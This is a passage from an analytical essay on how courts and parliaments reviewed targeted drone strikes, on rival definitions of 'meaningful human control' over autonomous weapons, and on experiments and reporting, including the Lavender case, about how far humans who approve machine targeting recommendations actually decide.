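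Collyer dismissed the families' suit anyway. No statute let them sue, so they had to rely on *Bivens*, a 1971 Supreme Court case that sometimes allows damages against federal officers who violate constitutional rights. Higher courts had repeatedly declined to extend it to military and national security matters. Both sides agreed that the families had no other remedy. Collyer wrote that officials who target a citizen abroad "must be trusted and expected" to follow the Constitution.

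Collyer never saw the classified declarations that Bates had read. She ordered the government to hand them over, but it refused, arguing that she could decide the legal points without them, and the plaintiffs agreed with that argument. Collyer complained of the government's "truculent opposition" and wrote that she would have let the case continue if she had not been able to piece together enough facts from public records. The best evidence in those records was the guilty plea of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 and said in his plea that he had conspired with al-Aulaqi. This was much better evidence than an official's assurance, but it was about a plot nearly two years before the strike. The public had only the attorney general's word and a reference to classified information to support the claim that al-Aulaqi was still planning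 attacks when he died.

### A Yemeni family and a journalist in Syria

Foreigners had even less success. On 29 August 2012 an American strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. It also killed the three strangers they had gone to meet, who had asked to see Salem. In *Jaber v. United States* the family asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. They argued that they were challenging just one application of American policy, not the policy itself.

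The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case in 2017 as a political question, relying, as Bates had, on the precedent from the Sudan case. The judges worked from the family's complaint and did not examine the intelligence behind the strike. Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate one. In it she accepted that the precedent bound her, called congressional oversight "a joke", and asked who would check this power if judges would not.

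Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who reported from rebel-held Syria, sued on his own behalf, so he did not need a next friend. He said that five air strikes had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016, and he concluded that his government had put him on a kill list. He asked for a chance to answer the accusation against him before he was killed. In 2018 Collyer let his claim proceed because she thought a court could decide whether the Constitution entitled him to that chance.

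The government then invoked state secrets and would neither confirm nor deny that Kareem was on a list. In 2019 Collyer accepted that the case could not continue without that information. In 2021 the appeals court dismissed the suit on a different ground. It held that Kareem lacked standing because, with so many forces bombing that part of Syria, he had not plausibly shown that the United States had attacked him or that he was the target.

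That may well be right about the five explosions. But it leaves anyone in Kareem's position with a nearly impossible task, because the best proof of being on a list is the list itself, which the government may keep secret.

### The United Kingdom: two committees and the missing papers

On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone strike near Raqqa, Syria, killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined Islamic State. It also killed another Briton, Ruhul Amin. Parliament had approved air strikes in Iraq but not yet in Syria. On 7 September Prime Minister David Cameron told MPs about the strike. He said that Khan had been planning attacks in Britain, that the attorney general had confirmed the legal basis and that the defence secretary had authorised the operation.

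Two parliamentary committees looked into the Khan strike. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *The Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2016), examined the policy, taking evidence from the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, and left the intelligence on Khan to others. Ministers denied having a "targeted killing policy", but the committee concluded that they had a policy of using lethal force abroad, even outside armed conflict, against people they suspected of planning an imminent attack on the UK. It accepted that the Khan strike was part of the armed conflict with Islamic State. It also asked the government to explain its understanding of "imminent" and to allow independent scrutiny after such strikes.

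The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members may read secret material, reported in *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017) that Khan had posed a very serious threat. The members had seen intelligence from the agencies and could test that claim, whereas no American judge had tested the equivalent claim about al-Aulaqi. But the government withheld the papers on which ministers had based their decision. The committee protested but had no power to do more, so it could not establish whether ministers had properly considered alternatives to killing Khan or how they had weighed the legal advice.

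### Germany: the same Yemeni strike, seen from Ramstein

Members of the bin Ali Jaber family had meanwhile also gone to court in Germany. They asked the courts to make the German government stop the United States from using Ramstein, an American air base there, for unlawful strikes. A satellite relay station at the base carries signals between drone crews in the United States and aircraft over Yemen.

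A court in Cologne rejected the claim in 2015, but the higher administrative court in Münster partly upheld it in 2019. Working from public sources, the Münster judges found weighty indications that at least some American strikes in Yemen broke international law. They ordered the German government to check whether the use of Ramstein was lawful and, if necessary, to press the United States to comply. Courts rarely order governments to act on drone strikes, and the Federal Administrative Court overturned this order in 2020, partly because Germany had already consulted the Americans and received assurances.

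The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the family's complaint on 15 July 2025. The judges held that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad from another state if the case has a sufficient connection to German authority and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. They did not decide whether a relay station was a sufficient connection. The complaint failed on the second condition, because the family had not shown that the United States used unacceptable criteria to tell fighters from civilians, and because the German government has wide latitude in judging an ally's conduct. To meet this test, future claimants would have to prove a pattern in targeting decisions whose files neither they nor the German courts can obtain.

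### Why judges held back

Many of the American judges' reasons are about competence. Bates, quoting an earlier case, said that judges have "no covert agents, no intelligence sources, and no policy advisors". This is a good reason not to let them plan a campaign, but it is less convincing when the dispute is over whether a man is who officials say he is, a kind of question judges deal with constantly. They already read secret intelligence when prisoners at Guantanamo Bay challenge their detention. Bates answered that the Constitution expressly gives judges a role in detention, and that those cases concern things the government has already done. He himself also asked why officials need a judge's approval to spy on an American abroad but not to kill one.

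Barak left military judgement to the commander and asked whether a reasonable commander could have reached the decision. The main failure the Shehadeh commission found was that the planners didn't know who was in the garage, which wasn't especially technical either.

Speed is a stronger objection, at least to having a judge approve the strike itself. Nasser al-Aulaqi's lawyers conceded that a court could not assess an imminent threat in real time, and proposed that it punish violations afterwards. Bates rejected this too, on the ground that judges should not second-guess a military decision in hindsight. But the decision to put someone on a target list can be slow. Attorney General Eric Holder later wrote that the administration had told congressional committees in February 2010 that it had approved lethal force against al-Aulaqi's son Anwar, who was killed some 19 months later. A judge could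 have reviewed the listing in that time, though not whether the threat was still imminent on the day of the strike.

Nearly every opinion gives the separation of powers as a reason. The Constitution gives war powers to Congress and the president, whom voters can remove, and Collyer added that officials who feared lawsuits might hesitate to defend the country. She also acknowledged that the purpose of a *Bivens* suit is to deter officers from acting unconstitutionally, so some hesitation is intended. Voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about, but Congress does hear about strikes. Senator Dianne Feinstein said in 2013 that the Senate Intelligence Committee had held 35 meetings on strikes and received key details shortly after each strike. Brown's word "joke" therefore seems too harsh a description of Congress's effort, but Congress has not created the remedy that Collyer said only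 it could provide.

### Who saw the evidence and who could act on it

Courts and inquiries seldom had both access to the evidence and the power to act on it. Judge Bates in 2010, and Judge Collyer in Kareem's case, could have obtained the government's secrets and ruled while the man concerned was alive, but both dismissed the suit without deciding whether he was a lawful target. Israel's Supreme Court brought about the clearest lasting change, though it had not examined any individual killing. The Shehadeh commission found that the court's 2006 judgment had a "decisive impact" on how the security services treat the risk to civilians, but that assessment rests largely on the services' own account.

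| Reviewer | What they could see | What they could do, and did |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Supreme Court, 2006 | Arguments about the policy | Bind the government; set four conditions |
| Shehadeh commission, 2011 | Secret material and officials' testimony | Recommend; proposed changes to procedure |
| Bates, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, 2010 | Classified declarations | Forbid a strike; dismissed the case |
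| Collyer, *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta*, 2014 | Public records only | Award damages if the law allowed; found no remedy |
| Appeals court, *Jaber*, 2017 | The family's complaint | Declare a strike unlawful; dismissed the case |
| Appeals court, Kareem's suit, 2021 | Ruled on the complaint | Let the suit continue; dismissed it for lack of standing |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2016 | Ministers' evidence on policy | Recommend; asked for clearer rules |
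| Intelligence and Security Committee, 2017 | Intelligence on Khan, but not the ministers' papers | Report; protested at what was missing |
| German courts, 2015 to 2025 | Public evidence about American strikes | Give orders to the German government; one did, and a higher court reversed it |

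## From 2013: attempts to define meaningful human control

The judges and committees that examined named-target strikes never had to ask whether people controlled the missiles, because people plainly did. A separate debate began in 2013 over weapons that might pick their own targets. Its central phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

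A British minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports a possible target to one that fires by itself. The ministry thought this could be legal if the system properly assessed the law's requirements. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so a bare promise of human control rules out almost nothing. It listed minimum requirements for the control to be meaningful:

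- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting each object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- Action: a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

Meaningful human control had to cover each individual attack. One attack might hit several objects, but a weapon would be outside meaningful control if it went on to further attacks that each needed a separate assessment of the target and the surroundings.

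The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before its meaning was settled. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* counted at least nine states that brought up human control at the Geneva talks in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015. People often left off the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that it was no longer clear whether people who used the phrase wanted control over a weapon, over some of its functions or over an attack.

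### Why a human should be in control

One argument is that weapons without human control would break the law of war. Telling a fighter from a civilian can depend on a tone of voice or the way someone stands, and Human Rights Watch argued that people read such signs well because they can identify with other people. Article 36 added that proportionality has no fixed point at which civilian harm outweighs military advantage. Somebody has to make a moral judgement, so it is a mistake to treat the rule as a software testing problem. Existing treaties also distinguish between weapons by whether a person controls them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, but not mines that a watching soldier detonates.

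*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) separated two views of the requirement for human control. The first treats human control as a means of keeping weapons within existing law. The second treats it as a new rule, so a weapon could comply with every existing rule and still be illegal. The argument from compliance supports human control only as a means. If machines became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, it would become an argument for using the machines.

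The dignity argument applies no matter how accurate the machine is. Human Rights Watch holds that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth or what its loss means, so letting it decide who dies deprives the victim of dignity. A person who has to decide may also feel pity and hold fire. The philosopher Robert Sparrow based his argument on the relationship between enemies, who must still acknowledge each other as persons. He argued that when a machine launches the attack, nobody has decided whether this target should live or die.

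Susanne Burri, also a philosopher, answered that a robot following its algorithms shows its targets no disrespect, just as a lion shows none to its prey. This seems to miss the complaint, which is against the people who sent the robot. But soldiers have long fired artillery at people they never saw or considered individually, so the dignity argument, taken strictly, would condemn much of ordinary warfare.

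The worry that most shaped the definitions is the responsibility gap, in which a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it, but no person is to blame. A court normally needs proof of intent or knowledge to convict someone of a war crime. The machine has neither, and punishing it would be meaningless. The commander did not choose the victim and perhaps could not have foreseen whom the weapon would attack. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but only if they had effective control over those subordinates. The programmers and the manufacturer can reply that they could not test for every situation on a battlefield. Horowitz and Scharre give a real example from the Iraq war in 2003, when the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

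Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, dispute that there is a gap in responsibility. They point out that people make a series of decisions before any such weapon reaches the field, so a chain of responsibility always exists. That is true, but many small contributions may not add up to a crime by anyone. A court might find, at most, that the commander was reckless. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, notes that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities.

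### The official and the drone

Suppose a defence minister enters the identity of the corruption witness from the earlier example into a control system, with photographs and a voice recording. Nobody else has seen the man's file. An armed drone searches a district, finds him and kills him. Nothing malfunctions. The minister has trained on the system and knows how often it mistakes one face for another. The minister also watches the video, has plenty of time and could abort the strike at any moment, but does not.

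Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes three senses of responsibility: deserving blame or punishment, being the person who can explain and justify the act, and being the person whose values the act expresses. The minister is responsible in all three senses, so there is no responsibility gap. But someone who deserves punishment may not receive it. The al-Aulaqi and Khan families knew which officials to sue and still had no remedy. The dignity argument doesn't help the witness much either, because a person did think about him and decide that he should die.

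The strike easily meets Article 36's information requirement. It also meets the requirement of a positive act if entering the identity and launching the drone counts as starting the attack. That is less certain if the drone then searches for three days. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) separates weapons for which a commander specifies where and when force will land from weapons that apply force to a "what", meaning anything that fits a target profile. The minister has supplied a "what" that fits one man, and the drone determines where and when. Article 36 did not specify to whom the attackers must be accountable, and a minister may be accountable to nobody who knows about the strike.

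### Informed decisions, and who has to make them

Horowitz and Scharre, two defence analysts at an American think tank, based their definition on how armed forces already fight. They were responding to a 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on robotic weapons. The proposal required commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that soldiers have lacked a perfect view of their targets since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, but they still count this as control. As an example of a lack of control, they describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever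 a light bulb comes on.

From this they drew three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared the operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

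The minister satisfies all three components. The second requires the information to act lawfully, which the minister has. The more certain the minister is that the witness is a civilian, the more clearly the minister meets this requirement. Horowitz and Scharre also left open how high in the chain of command the decision may be made, so a senior commander who only sets the rules of engagement might count as exercising meaningful control.

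Roff and Moyes closed off that possibility. They began with two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, without understanding, is not control. Their definition has four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
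- A human acts in time, and someone or something can still intervene in time.
- There is accountability to a certain standard.

These elements apply to design and training before a war, to attacks during it, and to accountability for those attacks afterwards. During attacks, humans must exercise control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which a human has to make a legal judgement, and not only through orders from the operational or strategic level.

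The minister fails under that wording. Roff and Moyes reasoned that commanders know less about the place and moment of an attack as the idea of an "attack" grows broader, but this minister knows everything about both. Still, a country that applied the rule literally would need a second person, close to the strike, to make a separate legal judgement about the witness. That person might notice that the witness isn't a fighter, but would also be the minister's subordinate. Roff and Moyes come closer than most to covering deliberate abuse, because they want sanctions that fit the wrongdoing, "whether intentional or inadvertent", but they did not specify who would impose them on a minister.

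### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its definition from the philosophy of free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia doesn't meet the first condition, because even strong reasons have no effect, and a victim of brainwashing doesn't meet the second, because the reasons are somebody else's. The paper extends both conditions to whole systems of people and machines.

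The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many people and layers of software lie between the human and the effect. The system must also respond to the facts. The test for this is adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick's test of knowledge. If children were at the target, the system would report children, and if there were none, it would not. A system that has been right so far can still fail this test. One image classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

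The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon, then nobody meets the condition and there is a responsibility gap.

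The minister's strike meets both conditions. The drone would have held fire if it had found a different man, and would have turned back if the minister had changed their mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. They imagine a commander who deliberately makes an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. Both conditions hold, they conclude, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly guilty. They consider meaningful human control necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be morally good.

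The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons are relevant, so it could still exclude the minister's. In their example, a driverless car should follow the traffic rules that society has set, not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. A drone might likewise have to follow reasons that a legislature or court would accept, which would not include a wish to silence a witness. But the drone receives only the target's identity, so somebody would have to examine the reasons for choosing that target before the identity was entered.

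Kozlovski also argues that the relevant reasons may not settle what to do. If several lawful targets matter about equally, the minister can choose one because of an old grudge, and the system will still have tracked every reason it was supposed to.

### Levels of control that vary with the weapon

Other definitions rank the ways in which a person and a machine can share the work. In 2018 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, gave a verdict on each of five levels:

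1. A human deliberates about the target before starting any attack. This is the ideal.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. This may be acceptable if the human has time to deliberate.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it. This is unacceptable, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking (automation bias).
4. A program selects the target and a human has a short time to veto the attack. This is unacceptable.
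5. A program selects the target and attacks without a human. This is unacceptable.

Sharkey's reasons come from psychology. When people think quickly and automatically, they suppress doubt and ignore whatever is out of view. For example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile to someone who hasn't seen the wolf hunting his goats. Sharkey therefore sets five conditions for a commander or operator: full awareness of the target area when the attack begins, the ability to notice and react to changes, active mental participation, enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

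The strike's level of control depends on what counts as selecting a target. If naming the man counts, the minister selected him and the strike is at level 1. If selecting means identifying a figure in the street as that man, the drone selected him and the minister had only a veto, which is level 4. A minister who studies the video and recognises the man independently seems to meet all five conditions, but one who just lets the drone proceed is not actively participating.

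Sharkey's verdicts are the same for every weapon, so they would also rule out the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. Another account uses the same scale, with small changes, but lets the required level of control vary. It derives a human role from each argument for control. As a "fail-safe actor", the human stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the human meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the attack breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that no machine takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

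Levels 1 and 2 are then the default for all weapons, and states can agree on exceptions. Each exception is an if-then rule about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Supervision with a veto is enough for a weapon that only defends against objects such as incoming missiles and operates in a largely predictable setting. Level 3 approval can be enough against people on the high seas or in a desert with no civilians, or when humans chose the target during planning. If the weapon can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm, the requirement should normally become stricter again.

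The minister fills all three roles. The minister could have stopped a malfunction, had the intent that a prosecutor would need to prove, and made the moral decision, even if it was a bad one. The levels of control are more of an obstacle, because the power to veto is not enough for an attack on a person. The drone would need approval before firing, which the minister would give.

### Vagueness, and control before launch

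Critics complain that nobody knows what "meaningful" requires. Holland Michel writes in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (2026) that some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who coded part of the targeting software. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the legal scholar Masoud Zamani writes that armed forces do not use the term. Zamani also objects that a list of elements drawn from states' 2024 submissions to the United Nations mixes legal duties with engineering features, such as the ability to switch a weapon off. Some munitions cannot be recalled after launch, whereas software that plans whole operations raises different problems. The United States prefers the term "judgment", partly because it thinks no single level of it suits every situation.

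Roff and Moyes's answer was that "meaningful" only signals that governments still need to work out which form of control is necessary. This is a reasonable defence of using the term to start negotiations, but a poor one for leaving it undefined in a finished rule, especially if commanders could face criminal charges for using a weapon without meaningful control, as Human Rights Watch wants.

Another objection is that most definitions focus on control at the wrong time. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures exercise enough control before launch, even if no human takes part in the final attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be close to the attack in time or space, but doubt that the procedures are enough by themselves. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can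 obey the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could hack it and whether anyone could switch it off quickly, and might well misjudge some of these.

If control before launch is enough, as Roorda argues, the minister who names the witness doesn't need to watch the video. The argument is convincing for a fixed target such as a bunker, which will still be there when the missile arrives, but weaker for weapons that search for a target after launch. Israel's Harpy NG drone can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and in that time the enemy can move a radar next to a school. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow even the short search of the Brimstone missile's autonomous mode, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a change that would let a person select the target by laser.

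### Command, embedded judgment and mindfulness

Hepworth and colleagues argued in 2026 for letting some systems operate off the loop. They called it paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then limit them so that a human can supervise everything they do. An enemy can jam the link to the operator, and waiting for a human gives up the speed that makes the machine useful. They proposed "meaningful human command" instead, a term they traced to a 2023 paper by another researcher. Their version follows mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine acts within them.

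Their example is an unarmed autonomous vehicle taking an unconscious soldier to surgery. It has orders to notify the commander and recommend a course of action if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it goes ahead, and the commander approves the detour once the news arrives. This is a good argument for letting a rescue vehicle act when out of contact, since waiting might kill the patient, but it does not carry over easily to weapons. An armed drone with the same discretion could exceed a limit on force when it cannot reach anyone who might refuse, and any approval would come after someone had been killed.

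The minister could easily meet this standard, because naming a man and setting limits for the drone is roughly what a commander does. Command involves authority, which the other definitions mostly leave out, but mission command is meant to carry out the commander's intent, not to question it. Hepworth and colleagues want designers to build in legal and ethical constraints. These might prevent an attack on a school, but a machine that has only a face and a voice to match cannot detect that the man is a witness.

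Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides human judgment among developers, commanders and operators, unlike definitions that put one person in charge of the decisive moment. Developers exercise judgment when they choose training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders exercise it when they limit the area, the time and the kinds of target. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and can stop it, but they may be tired, overloaded or slower than the machine, and in some ways they have the least control. This is a more realistic account of how people control a complicated weapon. In the example, though, the minister acts as both commander and operator, and the developers finished their work before anyone had named the witness.

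Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful". A mindful user is present, undistracted and alert to their own biases. Software could help by making the user check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether the user had paid attention or simply trusted the machine. That question is useful for detecting carelessness, but it would not identify a user who paid close attention while committing murder.

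### What each definition would need to add

None of these accounts of control requires a proper motive, or requires anyone independent of the minister to see the file. The additions below would bring each account closer to stopping the strike.

| Account | Does the minister's strike satisfy it? | What it would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Mostly; accountability is left open | A named body to which the official must answer |
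| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | Confirmation by someone else that the attack is lawful |
| Roff and Moyes | Not on its wording, since a minister is above the tactical level | Protection for a tactical commander who refuses, and a body able to punish a minister |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes | A rule on whose reasons count, and a check of the official's reasons before launch |
| Sharkey | Yes, if naming the man counts as selecting him and the minister takes an active part | A second person who deliberates about why the man is a target |
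| Three roles for the human | The roles, yes; the levels require approval before firing | A fail-safe person who can stop deliberate abuse as well as malfunctions |
| Meaningful human command, Hepworth and colleagues | Yes | Limits on who may order a named person's death, and on what grounds |
| Embedded human judgment, Just Security | Yes, if the developers did their part | Different people as commander and operator, both with access to the file |
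| Mindful control, Holland Michel | Yes, if the minister pays attention | An inquiry into the user's purpose |

In fairness, these definitions were mainly meant to address the risk of a machine killing the wrong person, and this drone kills the person the minister wanted dead. But if a treaty or policy adopted one of the definitions and nothing else, the minister could truthfully claim to have followed it.

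Motive is probably the hardest of the missing conditions to enforce, because nobody can inspect it directly and a minister who wants a witness killed will describe him in the file as a terrorist. Legal authority is easier to define, but requiring it does not stop a minister who already has it. An outside reviewer who could see the evidence and delay the strike would only need to show that the target was not a fighter, without proving the minister's motive.

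## Experiments and wars to 2026: how much the human approver decides

An outside reviewer who only glanced at the file would not save the minister's witness. Armed forces already employ people to review targets proposed by software, and there is some evidence from laboratories and wars on how much those people decide. Much of it concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily.

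### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The air-defence system had classified the Tornado from its radar track as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the battery's crew sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist.

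The crew that fired on the Tornado could have held fire, so a human was in the loop. But they had a minute to decide, and their only view of the aircraft was a screen that showed it as a missile. It is hard to say how much of the mistake came from automation bias and how much from the lack of other information.

Trusting machines too little can also lead to fatal errors. In 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Psychologists call this kind of error algorithm aversion.

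### Experiments with machine advice

To measure both errors, Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants identified aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds, a teammate then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

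People changed their answers more often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing. Their trust also varied with their knowledge of AI. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the excess trust levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly, so the study is least informative about trained specialists, the people an army would want in the job.

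In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. On the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the algorithm's advice for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the algorithm was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimates rose to 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

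The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, which it would be if the label were true. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the label had no bearing on its accuracy. The cadets were deferring to someone else's assurance about the machine, and in an army that assurance comes from superiors.

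Both groups also failed to switch after correct advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust of algorithms, since it seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The results also call for caution because fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, none had yet commanded troops as an officer, and the civilians answered three years earlier, when most people had less experience of AI. The cadets may have done better because of their training or because of who gets into West Point. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far on how future officers handle bad machine advice, and it is fairly encouraging.

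Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. In their drone simulation, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the missing symbol from memory, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot told participants it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

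The first experiment used 135 people from a university and the second 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent and from 65 to 41 per cent respectively. They also reversed their decision about whether to kill in more than 60 per cent of such cases. The robot's appearance made little difference, and participants still changed their minds 65 per cent of the time when the machine responded only through a text box. They gave way less often when they had first identified the target as civilian, so the prospect of killing innocent people had some effect.

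Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a dramatic tendency to overtrust AI, but the participants had some reason to trust the robot. They rated it as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them whether any answer was right. The number of disagreements would not have shown them that the robot was unreliable either. Two independent observers who are each right 72 per cent of the time will disagree in about 40 per cent of cases, or roughly five rounds out of twelve, and the robot disagreed in about six.

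The two studies' results differ partly because Holbrook and colleagues considered only the cases in which the machine disagreed. A difference between the tasks seems more important. A cadet who doubted the algorithm could compare the aircraft with the guide, while a participant in the drone simulation had only the memory of an image shown for less than a second. People seem to resist bad advice fairly well when they can check it against something else and poorly when they can't.

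### What a laboratory task leaves out

None of these participants had to answer to a superior for their decisions. A cadet who rejected the algorithm's advice did not have to explain to a colonel why the day's target list was short, and a student who held back the missile faced no penalty. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show how people decide in the tenth hour of a shift.

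In both studies the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a system in service may be right nine times in ten. The studies therefore probably overstate how well reviewers would perform in war. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

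The experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. People also make errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine has raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

The effect of orders is also missing. Kahn and colleagues observe that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than they should, the resulting errors come from decisions high in the organisation rather than from bias in the operator. They suggest studying this through experiments with whole teams.

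### Lavender and the Gaza war

Israeli intelligence officers say the army issued orders of that kind in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, is based on the accounts of six officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They described Lavender as software that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members and searched for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. At its peak it marked 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior.

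In earlier wars the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence on each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target for such strikes. Its analysts could not cross-check the evidence on tens of thousands of people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand several hundred of the names picked by the Lavender software and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone.

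A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, only to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A separate review of likely civilian harm followed. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Most of Lavender's mistakes, according to B., arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking for a male voice would not catch those mistakes.

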